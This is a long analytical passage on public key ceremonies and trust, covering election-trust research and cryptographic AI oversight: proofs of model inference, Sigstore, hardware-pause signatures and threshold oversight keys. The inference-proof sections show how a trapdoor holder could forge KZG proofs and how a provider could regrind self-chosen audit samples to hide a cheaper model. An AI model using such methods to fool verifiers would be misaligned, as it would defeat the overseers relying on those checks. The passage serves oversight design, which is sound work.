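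One of the two Colorado videos explained a risk-limiting audit in Denver, and it is the closest of the ten videos to a recording of a ceremony. In the other, a Democratic and a Republican secretary of state vouched for the election together. The two videos raised trust by 0.09 on average. The main analysis pooled them, as planned in advance, so this figure cannot separate the effect of seeing an audit from the effect of hearing two politicians agree.

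People seem to have paid attention to the content. Videos about their own state had a much smaller effect on trust in other states' elections (0.04 points) than on trust in their own state's. In a second experiment, videos from Virginia and from Maricopa County in Arizona raised trust in other states' elections but had no significant effect on trust in people's own. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, both answers should have risen together. The Maricopa video described specific safeguards, while the Virginia one appealed to patriotism and introduced local clerks. The Maricopa video reduced belief in fraud somewhat more, though the evidence for the difference was weak.

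The videos changed what people said about elections but had no detectable effect on their intention to vote in 2024 (0.006 points on a five-point scale).

Two other projects showed people the results of real audits. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,439 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, some explored an interactive website with images of actual ballots from Leon County, and a control group saw neither. The researchers concluded that viewing an audit can increase confidence, that the format matters and that the interactive version shows promise. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment in which people saw a graphic about an audit's process, its results or both, or one about recycling. Every audit graphic raised the share of people who were confident in that jurisdiction's elections, but did not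 seem to raise confidence in elections elsewhere.

In July 2024, researchers at UC San Diego tested videos on 1,515 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. A short video about a few protections, such as checking signatures, raised trust more than a longer one that covered the same protections and listed many others. A ceremony's full recording runs for hours, so an edited clip would probably persuade more people, but an expert could not use it to check anything.

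In these experiments the researchers showed people the material, and most paid attention. Gaudette and colleagues asked a question that only someone who had watched the local video could answer, and 91% got it right. Outside a survey, few people may see such a video. Gaudette and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 41% of voters knew that officials test voting machines for accuracy, though 74% said that knowing it would make them more confident. *Voter trust* (2023), another review, concludes that researchers know little about how such messages work in the real world. In *Can informational videos increase trust in elections?* (2024), Kousser, Gaudette and colleagues advise officials that videos can raise trust but don't always.

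### How long the effect lasts, and whom it misses

The effect of a single video on trust seems to fade within a week. Before the 2024 presidential election, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people an official video on election security, a video of Donald Trump alleging fraud, both in that order, or something unrelated (*Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*). Trust in the count rose among people who saw the security video, even if they then saw the fraud video, and fell among those who saw only the fraud video. When the researchers surveyed the same people a week later, they found no evidence of any effect.

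They recommend repeating the message, but admit that nobody has tested the effect of repetition. ICANN already repeats its ceremony every few months, but only people who watch more than once get the message repeatedly.

Supporters of a losing side are harder to persuade than the video experiments suggest. Gaudette and colleagues found that Republicans, and people who began with the least trust, did respond. But the Center for Election Innovation & Research (2021) reported that many Trump supporters in its survey of 1,600 voters distrusted the 2020 result, even though the election had more audits than any before it and nearly 95% of voters used paper ballots that officials could audit. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the count was sound. Distrust might have been worse without the audits, but an accurate, well-checked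 count wasn't enough to convince these voters.

Much of the distrust had other causes. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* reports an experiment after the 2018 midterms in which hearing claims of fraud lowered confidence, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Gaudette and colleagues summarise research in which a losing candidate's supporters became less trusting even when the candidate made no allegations, and the winner's supporters became more trusting as soon as they heard the result. Respected messengers do not always raise trust. In one study, statements by Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger, both prominent Republicans, had no effect on trust in elections.

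Visible problems in a procedure can also reduce trust. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* reports an experiment with nearly 10,000 Americans in which news of a longer-than-expected vote count caused a large fall in trust. Explaining beforehand why a count might take a long time counteracted the fall. Organisers of a key ceremony will probably lose less trust over a jammed safe if they have already told people what happens when one jams.

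### Opening the meeting or explaining the decision

Research on government decisions gives less support to the idea that openness builds trust. Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, ran an experiment with over 1,000 participants. She found that transparency "has different effects in different policy areas", so officials cannot count on it to help in all of them (summarised in IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014).

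Related experiments presented people with imaginary decisions at a school. People were more willing to accept how a decision was made if they could see the reasoning. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could also gain this acceptance by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards.

Publishing an explanation would be a cheap alternative to a livestream, but it would address some doubts better than others. An explanation can show why a council chose one plan over another, and readers can judge the reasons. But if they want to know whether somebody copied a key, an account from the person who might have copied it is of little use. Explanations could be more useful for choices about the ceremony, such as who holds the cards and why the equipment is in a particular country.

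Seeing more can also lower people's opinion of an institution. Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, gave people different amounts of access to a local council's minutes. Those who saw more of them rated the council as less competent than people who had not looked. An earlier conference version, *Transparency of local public decision-making*, reports 156 participants and minutes about a plan to reduce air pollution. It raises the possibility that people become disenchanted when they see a council muddling through. A ceremony follows a script, so viewers should see less muddling. But its logs record every faulty disc and torn bag, which may reassure an expert but make a newcomer wonder what else went wrong.

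### Letting people check for themselves

Estonia has the best records of what people do when they can run a cryptographic check. Citizens have been able to vote online since 2005 and, since 2013, to check that malicious software on their computer did not change their vote.

The voter's computer encrypts the vote with a random number, sends it to the election server and displays a QR code. The voter scans the code with a phone, which reads the random number and downloads the encrypted vote from the server. The phone encrypts the candidates' names with the same random number to find the one that matches the downloaded vote, then shows that candidate on the screen. Someone who changed the vote would have to control both devices to hide the change. Voters can check their vote this way for only 30 minutes, which makes it harder for someone to force them to prove how they voted.

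Few Estonian online voters verify their votes. Solvak's *Does Vote Verification Work* (2020) reports that voters verified between 3.4% and 5.3% of online votes in the six elections from 2013 to 2019. *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol* (Hilt, Sein and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of 5.5% for 2023. The rate reached nearly 10% in the 2024 European election, a record at the time, according to *I-voting* (2025), a page by RIA, the state authority that runs the system. Lack of awareness is only part of the explanation, because a 2023 survey found that 68% of online voters knew they could verify their votes.

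Voters who verify their votes differ from typical online voters. In the 2019 parliamentary election, the average online voter was a 45-year-old woman and the average verifier was a 40-year-old man. Voters using Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, verified 21% of their votes, while Windows users verified 5%. These figures are discouraging for anyone who expects the general public to recompute a trusted setup's transcript, which is far harder than scanning a barcode to verify a vote.

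Even a low rate of checking can protect all voters. Suppose malicious software changed 100 votes, and each affected voter independently had a 5.5% chance of checking. The chance that none of them would check is 0.945^100, or 0.35%. But a voter who finds a mismatch also has to report it. If only one in ten did, the chance of no report would be 58%.

That pessimistic assumption has some support. Hilt and colleagues interviewed 13 Estonians who had voted online and asked what they would think if the phone displayed the wrong candidate. Eight said they would suspect a technical error, and eight said they would wonder whether they had made a mistake. Only two of the 13 had ever tried to verify a vote, and one of them had failed after using the wrong app.

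When asked an open-ended question, none of the 13 participants identified the voter's own computer as the possible source of a problem, though the main purpose of the check is to detect problems there. Many thought the check was for catching their own mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong name. Two thought it could not detect anything important and existed only to provide artificial confidence, which is close to Schneier's definition of security theatre.

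Solvak compared verifiers with other voters using surveys totaling about 6,000 interviews. Verifiers were substantially more confident that the system had correctly taken their vote into account. This is the closest evidence that taking part raises trust, but it is only a correlation. People chose whether to verify, and those who did differed from other voters in many ways that could also affect confidence. Like contributors to a trusted setup, verifiers also had private evidence that could explain any extra confidence.

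The option to check may reassure people who never use it. After the interviewers explained the purpose of the check, eight of the 13 participants considered the voting system more trustworthy because of it, and four thought it made little difference. Twelve preferred a system that had it. The sample is tiny, and the researchers who explained the check may have seemed to favour it. Four participants also said the check would not win over people who already distrusted the government or the technology.

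### From counting ballots to generating a key

Most adults understand how to count pieces of paper and can imagine how somebody might cheat. Online voting lacks this advantage. Kulyk, Henzel and colleagues describe it in *Comparing “Challenge-Based” and “Code-Based” Internet Voting Verification Implementations* as adding invisibility and unfamiliarity to the process. Generating a cryptographic key is even less familiar, because it has no paper version for viewers to compare it with.

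People may need to understand a threat before they value the protection against it. *Intelligo Ut Confido* cites research in which participants understood a voting system's checks better after seeing a possible threat, such as a manipulated vote. Organisers of a key ceremony would therefore have to show an audience that had never worried about a stolen key what harm one could do. Hilt and colleagues warn that officials could cause distrust by explaining Estonia's check carelessly. A video about a key ceremony might affect trust more than an election video, because most viewers have no settled opinion about such ceremonies, but it could reduce trust.

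People's responses also depend on how they view the institutions involved. Kozminski University's *What drives internet voting* reports that Estonians' views of their institutions explain whether they vote online better than age or education does. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian body that promotes digital government, attributes trust in the system to decades of continuity rather than any single technology. Several of the 13 interviewees likewise said they trusted the state's digital services in general. In the United States, half of the national sample in Gaudette and colleagues' study named state and local officials as people they trusted to judge an election's fairness, well ahead of any news channel. The same words and pictures could have less effect coming from an organisation that viewers have never heard of.

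Even a public that responded perfectly to evidence should respond less to a key ceremony than to an election audit, because auditors can discover that the wrong candidate won, but witnesses to a ceremony cannot detect that a key has been copied.

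## AI oversight systems that rest on a ceremony or would need one

Few cryptographic proposals for AI oversight are in use. Most try to check whether the model people are using is the one that was tested. Some depend on a trapdoor that participants must destroy, and others on a signing key that somebody must keep. One would divide the power to stop AI hardware among several institutions.

| System | Secret it depends on | Status in late 2026 | What a ceremony could support |
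|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a committed model gave an answer | a trapdoor, in some designs | prototypes and developer tools | nobody kept the means to forge a proof |
| Proofs that a person wrote a text | a trapdoor | implemented, not deployed | nobody kept the means to forge a proof |
| Signatures on model files through Sigstore | root signing keys | deployed | only the named holders have the root keys |
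| Weekly permission for AI hardware | signing keys of three international bodies | proposed | each body alone has its key |
| Safety cases that outsiders can check | attestation keys and a model in escrow | proposed | the file in escrow matches the published digest |

### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

A company that sells access to a model over the internet could secretly run a smaller, cheaper one, and customers would see only the answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a cryptographic remedy. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. If a regulator had tested the model behind that commitment, customers could check that they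 were getting the tested model.

Several of these systems use KZG commitments, which Ethereum also uses for its blobs, and therefore need powers-of-tau parameters. The provider treats the weights as a polynomial f and publishes an element that hides f(τ). To show that f(x) = y, the provider supplies a second element that hides the quotient (f(τ) − y)/(τ − x), and the verifier uses a pairing to check that the quotient times (τ − x) equals f(τ) − y. An honest provider can compute the second element without knowing τ, because f(X) − y is divisible by X − x when y = f(x).

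Let f(X) = 3X + 1 and τ = 6, counting modulo 11 as in the toy group. Then f(τ) = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The true value at x = 2 is 7, and dividing 3X − 6 by X − 2 gives a quotient of 3. The check passes because multiplying this quotient by τ − 2 = 4 gives 12, which is 1 modulo 11 and equals 8 − 7. If a cheat claims that the value is 5, the polynomial 3X − 4 does not divide evenly by X − 2, so in a real group a cheat who doesn't know τ could not construct the proof element. But anyone who knows that τ is 6 can instead find a number that gives 8 − 5 = 3 when multiplied by 4. That number is 9, since 36 is 3 modulo 11, and the false claim passes. A provider with the trapdoor could therefore commit to the tested model, run a cheaper one and still produce valid proofs.

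The tools that use KZG get their parameters from different places. Users of EZKL, an open-source program that turns a neural network into a circuit, download a parameter file with a single command. EZKL's *Setup* describes the file as common and public but does not name the ceremony behind it. EZKL's *Easy Zero-Knowledge Inference*, which gives instructions for an older version, points to ready-made parameters from Hermez, a blockchain project, and from the Perpetual Powers of Tau. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) also describes its system's parameters as the output of a powers-of-tau ceremony with at least one honest participant.

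In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) generated parameters with a test routine. They note that whoever runs such a routine may know the trapdoor, which doesn't matter for measuring speed, but that a real deployment would need parameters from "an authenticated ceremony".

The most popular ceremony, Ethereum's, would not suit an AI developer because its longest string has only 32,768 elements, far too few for the weights of a language model. The Perpetual Powers of Tau string has more than 530 million, according to *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a page on Ethereum's website. With that string, a provider could commit to a model with 70 billion weights in about 130 pieces. It had 80 contributions when Wang and colleagues counted them. That is plenty if at least one contributor was honest, but it would impress the public less than Ethereum's total.

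Even a sound ceremony protects only the users who receive its actual output. The security firm Zellic reviewed Brevis's proof toolkit, which is not an AI product, and found that it downloaded ceremony parameters and used them without checking their authenticity. Zellic recommended distributing a list of known digests with the software so that it could reject any file that didn't match.

### How close the proofs are to use

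Proving inference (running a trained model to get an answer) is still slow for large models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens (fragments of words) a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, both small models. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

Lim and Yong adapted DeepProve's code to Llama-2-70B, a much larger model, by dividing the computation into 163 chunks and proving only five. This took 21 minutes. Three of the five were a random sample of the 161 interior chunks, so a single bad interior chunk had less than a 2% chance of being sampled. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of catching it.

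The company Attestable reports a far higher speed, 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single processor. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that in mid-August the company had not disclosed its proof system, so outsiders could not review its security or tell whether it needed a trusted setup. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which oversight methods are feasible, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of inference as a product, and rated the method "Requires R&D".

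A different sort of public event would be useful for spot checks. Lim and Yong's program can derive its sample from the provider's own commitments. A dishonest provider can therefore fabricate part of the computation, see which chunks the sample would include, and start again if they contain the fabrication. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if a sample had a 99% chance of catching the fabrication, the provider would need only about 100 attempts, or little more than a second.

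The remedy is to choose the sample with a random number that nobody knows until the provider has submitted its one set of commitments. The number could come from an auditor or a public beacon. Colorado's election officials roll dice for the same reason. Like those dice rolls, a public draw for AI audits would leave no lasting secret that someone could copy.

### Avoiding the trapdoor

Other designs for proving inference never create a trapdoor. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a commitment that relies on the discrete logarithm problem but needs no secret setup, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that also needs no secret setup. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to a model with hashes and error-correcting codes, and checks random samples of the computation while the provider's normal software runs unmodified.

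A trusted setup may improve performance very little. Xia and colleagues generated proofs for the same block of a language model using three commitment schemes. KZG, which needs a trusted setup, and Hyrax, which doesn't, came within about 7% of each other on proof size, proving time and checking time. Orion, a hash-based scheme, made proofs about seven times as large (6.56 megabytes) but took a third less time to produce them and less than half the time to check them. Orion also used a different number system, which may account for part of its speed.

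This was one block, and commitments took at most 5.5% of its proving time. In ZKTorch they took 56%, so the choice could matter more there. Still, an oversight body that can choose its own proof system should probably choose one without a trapdoor, so that it has no ceremony to defend.

The public would need to know what a valid proof means, whichever system is chosen. Lim and Yong warn that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", so somebody still has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model the company advertises. The public would also need to know the system's tolerances. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. A ceremony can support the claim that nobody forged the proof, but it can't show whether that tolerance is acceptable.

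### A certificate that a person wrote the text

*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* presents the clearest plan for a new ceremony. Its program records how someone types, including pauses and corrections, and proves that the pattern looks human without disclosing the recording. For an hour of writing, a laptop can generate the proof in 23 seconds, and a publisher can check it in about one second. The system uses Groth16, so anyone who kept the secret trapdoor created during setup could certify a chatbot's essay as human work.

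The plan reuses an existing powers-of-tau transcript, so only the circuit-specific phase remains to be run. At about eight minutes each, 50 contributors would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the figure of at least 50 a day is a capacity estimate rather than a turnout forecast. The paper cites a total of more than 90 contributors in six weeks for Zcash's second ceremony, but the second phase of that ceremony took about three months to reach that number, or roughly one contributor a day.

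The organisers would repeat the ceremony every 12 to 24 months, as the circuit or its model of normal typing changed. The program may reject the typing of older people, people with motor impairments and people who write in other scripts. Setting separate limits for such groups would make the program fairer, but the paper estimates that each group would need its own ceremony.

It suggests recruiting contributors from publishers, universities, civil-society auditors and research groups. Publishers and universities would rely on the proofs, so they have good reason to want a sound setup. But the list leaves out writers, who would have to let the software record them. The paper assumes that institutions will make the system compulsory and count a refusal as a failed check, and it treats whether they should as a separate question. Writers who object to being recorded would have little reason to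 accept it just because a university had deleted a random number.

Faking the typing is also easier than using the trapdoor. In simulations, three of the five kinds of forger got past the basic checks almost every time, mostly by keeping each feature of the fake typing inside the permitted range. Extra checks reduced a forger's estimated chance of success to less than one in a trillion per session, but adding them changes the circuit and so requires another ceremony. The system still can't reliably catch someone who types some passages and pastes in others from a chatbot, and it has no results from live use.

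### Sigstore and the keys behind signed model files

Sigstore is a free service for signing open-source software, and developers can also use it to sign a file of model weights. The developer obtains a digital certificate of identity and uses it to sign the file. A user then checks the signature and the certificate against Sigstore's trust root, a small file of public keys and rules. A valid signature shows who published the model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model passed a safety test or that a company is running that file in its data centre.

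Sigstore's trust root came from a key ceremony, which the project's post *A New Kind of Trust Root* invited people to watch live on CloudNative.tv, an online channel, on 18 June 2021. In CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), the organisers said they had reviewed every other ceremony they could find and applied their own principles, with "fun" as the most important.

They chose five key holders: Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway of Red Hat, Dan Lorenc of Google, Marina Moore of New York University and Santiago Torres-Arias of Purdue University. On the broadcast, each was to create a key on a hardware token, a small device that signs without releasing the key. The hosts would publish the five public keys on GitHub while viewers checked them, and then all five holders would sign the project's first rules. The organisers asked viewers to verify the signatures and spread the file's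 digest as widely as possible, on Twitter or even blockchains, and offered prizes.

The audience had a useful role, because once hundreds of people have their own copies of the digest, nobody can secretly replace the original root. The organisers also told readers that "Just watching the event helps!" Watching alone does not make a key more secure, but it could help if, as Chwe's theory suggests, developers adopt a trust root partly because they know that others have.

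Sigstore's key holders have more power than the DNSSEC representatives, who keep only the keys to boxes in somebody else's safe. Each Sigstore holder takes home a signing key, and under the default threshold in Sigstore's technical playbook, any three holders can change the rules or authorise new keys beneath the root. Three of the original five holders worked for Red Hat or Google, so staff of those companies could have reached the threshold without either of the two academics.

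The organisers planned to replace holders after about a year and a half on average, which would limit how long any one group had control and help when holders changed employers. Callaway had moved to Google by the time of Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust*, which lists him on the project's steering committee.

Later signings were more routine. Sigstore originally planned live meetings every four months, but according to its later instructions for key holders, it announces signing events in a Slack channel. Each holder reviews the proposed changes, signs them and submits the signature through GitHub. An expert can check these records at least as well as a broadcast, but few other people are likely to see them.

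Attestations also depend on preserved keys. Song points out that anyone who relies on an attestation must trust the chip vendor's root keys and firmware. It is unclear whether any vendor created its root keys in front of outside witnesses.

### Weekly permission for AI hardware

Signatures could also let institutions stop AI development. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests fitting industrial-scale AI hardware with a chip that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies provide fresh signatures every week. He would exempt consumer devices. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI seemed about to become dangerous.

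The same signatures would work on every machine, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would partly solve a problem with most signing keys, because a thief who had copied all three keys could not use them during a pause without everyone seeing the new signatures.

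Buterin would first try making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it causes, and would turn to the hardware scheme only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He regards both as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in a few years.

The scheme also reverses the priorities of DNSSEC, whose operators sign months ahead so that the system never stops. The three bodies must be able to stop the system, so they could not release signatures far in advance. Requiring all three to sign lets any one of them force a pause, but it also makes accidental pauses more likely. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidentally failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental pause per year would be 14%.

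The scheme is still a proposal and does not include a ceremony. A witnessed ceremony could show that each body had generated its own key on its own device. It would be harder to decide which three bodies should have this power and what would entitle them to use it.

### Safety cases that outsiders can check

Before releasing a model, a laboratory may publish a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, and ask outside auditors to examine its claims. Customers currently have no independent way to confirm that the laboratory tested the model they are using or published the complete record of the tests.

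A proposal from August 2026 has three steps. First, the laboratory would include a digest in the name of every version it deploys and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let an auditor repeat a test and compare the results. Second, it would run its safety tests in a secure enclave, which would record full transcripts and attest to them. Third, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit in advance to a condition for releasing it, such as public models having overtaken it on every risk the tests covered. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could link particular outputs to the model.

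The keepers of an escrowed model eventually publish it, unlike a trapdoor or a root key. Anyone could then compute its digest and repeat the tests, so a laboratory that had lied would risk exposure, though perhaps years too late to prevent harm. A ceremony could be useful earlier, when the model is deposited. Witnesses could watch the escrow holder compute the file's digest, compare it with the published one and confirm that the file opens, but they could not tell whether the laboratory's servers were running the same file.

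Some of the proposal's components are closer to use than others. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties could verify claims about AI systems. Proving which version of a model is running appeared feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. But many of the approaches discussed were "not yet ready to deploy at scale".

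Secure enclaves can already attest to the software on some AI chips, but they typically can't handle the largest models and offer little protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow, though researchers have been making them faster for two years. Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI processors can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. One researcher presented a prototype that overcomes this problem. Participants also discussed using sensors to infer what a data centre is doing from its power consumption. Neither repeating a computation nor measuring power requires a trapdoor or a root key, so oversight that relied on these methods would have less need for a ceremony.

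Nobody behind these systems proposes a ceremony to win public acceptance of AI oversight. The ceremony planned in the human-authorship paper is meant to prevent forgery, and Sigstore held its ceremony for open-source developers. The workshop summary does not mention ceremonies and is about producing evidence that AI developers, auditors and governments would accept from one another. Wang and colleagues come closest, observing that the organisers of trusted setups use elaborate public ceremonies to build confidence, but the setups they studied were mostly for cryptocurrency projects, whose users had chosen to take part.

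## A worked case: a public ceremony for an AI oversight key

This section uses an invented example to test whether a ceremony could win public acceptance for AI oversight. Suppose several governments agree to limit the training of AI models and set up an international agency to inspect data centres. The agency's programs run on inspection machines inside each data centre and record how the operator uses its chips. The agency identifies every approved program by its digest and signs the list of digests with an oversight key. The machines run only programs whose digests are on a signed list.

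The signature protects both sides. Without it, an operator could install a version that overlooks forbidden training, or a foreign government could install one that copies the operator's models. Whoever controlled the key could still do either.

Parts of the example resemble real proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes four ways to check on AI developers, including audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography. But the agency in the example, its rules and the probabilities used to test them are imaginary. Except for arguments credited to named authors, the objections and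 replies are untested inferences from the record of earlier ceremonies.

The closest precedent is a ceremony for a key that secures software downloads. NYU's *“Signing Ceremony” Marks Start of TUF/PyPI Deployment via PEP 458* reports that the Python Software Foundation livestreamed the creation of a key for its public library of Python software. The foundation's director of infrastructure and an engineer from Trail of Bits followed a published runbook. Programmers who disliked the arrangement could get their software elsewhere, but data centre operators would have to accept the agency's list.

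### Why one honest holder is not enough

One honest participant is enough to secure a trusted setup, where nobody needs the shares again. The same is not true for the agency's key, which it will need at every ceremony. The agency could get similar protection by requiring all seven holders to sign. One honest holder could then block any misuse, but one holder who was ill could also stop the agency from signing.

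In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, Buterin sorts systems by how many of their N participants have to behave as expected. A trusted setup needs only one. He calls a system that needs all N, with no backup if any fails, "dystopian". He also separates safety failures, in which something happens that the system was meant to prevent, from liveness failures, in which people temporarily cannot do something they want to do. By these measures, a key that needs all seven holders has the best possible safety and the worst possible liveness.

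A threshold key balances the risk that the agency can't act against the risk that the key is misused. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable on the day and a 5% chance of being corrupt, and that all these events are independent. If there are three holders and all must sign, the agency can't act when anyone is missing, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3%. Misuse takes three corrupt holders, which has a probability of 0.05^3, or 0.01%. If two signatures are enough, the agency can't act when at least two holders are unavailable, and misuse takes at least two corrupt holders. Each of these failures has a probability of 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3, or 0.7%. The same method gives the other rows.

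| Signatures needed | Chance that too few holders are available | Chance that enough holders are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 7 of 7 | 30% | less than one in a billion |

The last row applies the one-honest-participant rule to a key. Misuse becomes almost impossible, but the agency would have to cancel three ceremonies in ten. Requiring all three holders in a group of three also works badly, because with four ceremonies a year the agency would miss at least one in 46% of years. The association of cryptographers that lost its election result in 2025 had this kind of rule.

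The choice between 3 of 7 and 5 of 7 depends on which failure does more harm. If too few holders turn up, they can meet again the following week, but a wrongly approved program could copy a company's models before anybody noticed. That favours requiring five signatures to approve a program. Withdrawing a faulty program is more urgent, so it should need fewer signatures. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, which documents a system for signing software updates, describes a root file that lists the trusted keys for each role and the minimum number of signatures required. The agency could use such a file to require five signatures to add a program and three to suspend one. Three corrupt holders could then suspend sound software and prevent inspectors from using it, so a suspension would lapse after two weeks unless five holders confirmed it.

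Corrupt holders can also stay away on purpose. If all of them did, a 5-of-7 key would fail to act 2.4% of the time instead of 0.4%. The damage would depend on what happens when a list expires before a new one is signed. If data centres then had to stop, as under the weekly scheme in Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), any three of the agency's holders could shut down the industry by staying away. If data centres could keep running without inspection, the same three could end oversight. The agency should probably keep the last signed list in force until a new one replaces it.

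### Holders who share an employer or a government

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose three of the seven live in the same country, and that its government has a 2% chance of forcing all three to cooperate. With a threshold of three, those holders are enough, so the risk of misuse rises from 0.4% to 2.4%. With a threshold of five, the government also needs two of the other four, so the risk rises almost fiftyfold, but only to 0.03%. However, with a threshold of five the government could block every approval by ordering its three holders to stay at home, because only four would remain.

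The agency therefore needs to limit each government to two holders. Misusing a 5-of-7 key would then take holders from at least three countries, and blocking its use would take holders from at least two.

The agency would need a similar limit on how many holders share an employer. CNCF describes the five holders of Sigstore's keys as coming from a range of companies, industries and regions, but one holder later moved to Google, which changed the balance between companies without any change to the keys. The agency would have to replace a holder who took a job with another holder's employer, even if the holder had done nothing wrong.

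The devices that store the keys are a third link between holders. If all seven holders used the same manufacturer's product, one flaw could expose every key at once. If four used one make and three used another, a flaw in either make would expose at most four keys, one fewer than the five needed to approve a program.

### Who chooses the seven

Sigstore's organisers chose key holders for their expertise and experience in the Sigstore community. An agency that did the same would choose its friends. In the example, the two governments with the most AI chips name one holder each, and the other member states elect two. An association of data centre operators names one, and national science academies jointly name another. A public draw selects the seventh from volunteers who work for neither a government nor an AI company.

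Four of the seven key holders thus owe their places to governments, but approving a program takes five. Even if all the governments wanted the same lenient program, they would still have to persuade one of the other three holders.

The two leading powers might refuse to join on these terms and each insist that nothing pass without its own holder. The chance of a failed ceremony would then be at least 9.75%, because either power's holder could be ill. Letting each power name a deputy would reduce this to about 0.5%, assuming that holders and deputies fall ill independently. Requiring each power's approval would also give both a permanent veto over inspections of their own data centres.

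Each holder would keep a separate key, and the inspection machines would count valid signatures. *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* describes an alternative for the computers that run Ethereum, in which several machines hold shares of one key and sign jointly. A joint signature usually doesn't reveal who took part. Separate signatures are better for a public body because everyone can see which holders approved a program.

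### The script and the power to stop it

Thirty days before a ceremony, the agency publishes the draft list, the programs' source code and build instructions, and the results of its tests. Operators who want to evade inspection will study the code too. But the programs run on machines in the operators' own buildings, so a determined operator could probably reverse-engineer the programs without the published code.

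On the day, the participants check seals and serial numbers, much as at the root key ceremonies. A conductor reads out the steps. Sigstore's *root signing* lets the community elect a conductor who need not hold a key, but the agency would bar key holders from the job. Two computers from different manufacturers calculate the digest of the list, and every holder compares the result with one they calculated at home. Each holder then signs, or refuses and gives a reason.

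The livestream shows the table, the screens and the seals, but not the holders' PINs or anything about particular data centres. The agency also publishes the holders' names, since the public cannot judge seven anonymous people. Naming them makes them easier to threaten, which is why Zcash hid the names of some participants in 2016.

Anyone in the room can halt the ceremony. APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021) describes a strict rule of stopping at any unexplained discrepancy. That rule is harder to apply when some participants may want the ceremony to fail, because a witness paid to find fault with every bag could keep the agency from ever signing. In the example, a halt therefore lasts until the next morning, when five holders can vote to resume. The agency publishes the objection alongside the list.

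Sigstore's instructions say to move incomplete ceremonies that produced invalid files into a directory named "defunct". The agency would do the same, so that outsiders could count the failed ceremonies.

### What an outsider could recompute

Anyone with a computer could check the signatures and compare the list's digest with the one read aloud on the stream. A programmer could also rebuild each program from its source code and see whether its digest matched the one on the list. Rebuilding works as a check only if the build instructions always produce identical files, and Todd complained that Zcash's did not.

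An outsider could not tell from the published list whether other lists existed. Five corrupt holders might sign a second list in private and send it to a single data centre, where the machines would accept it. The agency could prevent this by programming the machines to accept a list only with proof that it had appeared in a public log, so that a bad list would have to be public before it could do any harm. Buterin suggests a similar requirement for his weekly signatures.

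No calculation can show whether somebody has copied a holder's key, or whether an inspection machine is connected to all of a data centre's chips. The agency would need inspectors on site to check the connections.

### Replacing a key

Holders serve staggered three-year terms. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposal for The Update Framework, describes a way to hand over to new holders. The existing holders sign a file containing the new public keys and the new threshold, and the change is valid once enough of them have signed.

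This is convenient, but five corrupt holders could use it to pass the key permanently to their allies. The agency therefore waits 90 days before putting a new set of keys into effect, during which a majority of member states can reject it.

The method also fails if too many keys disappear. If three holders lost theirs, the remaining four could not approve a list or appoint successors. Technicians would then have to install a new root file by hand in every data centre, while governments that distrust one another watched. To lower that risk, every holder would sign a test file each month, so the agency would discover a lost key while the others still worked.

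### A valid signature on a bad rule

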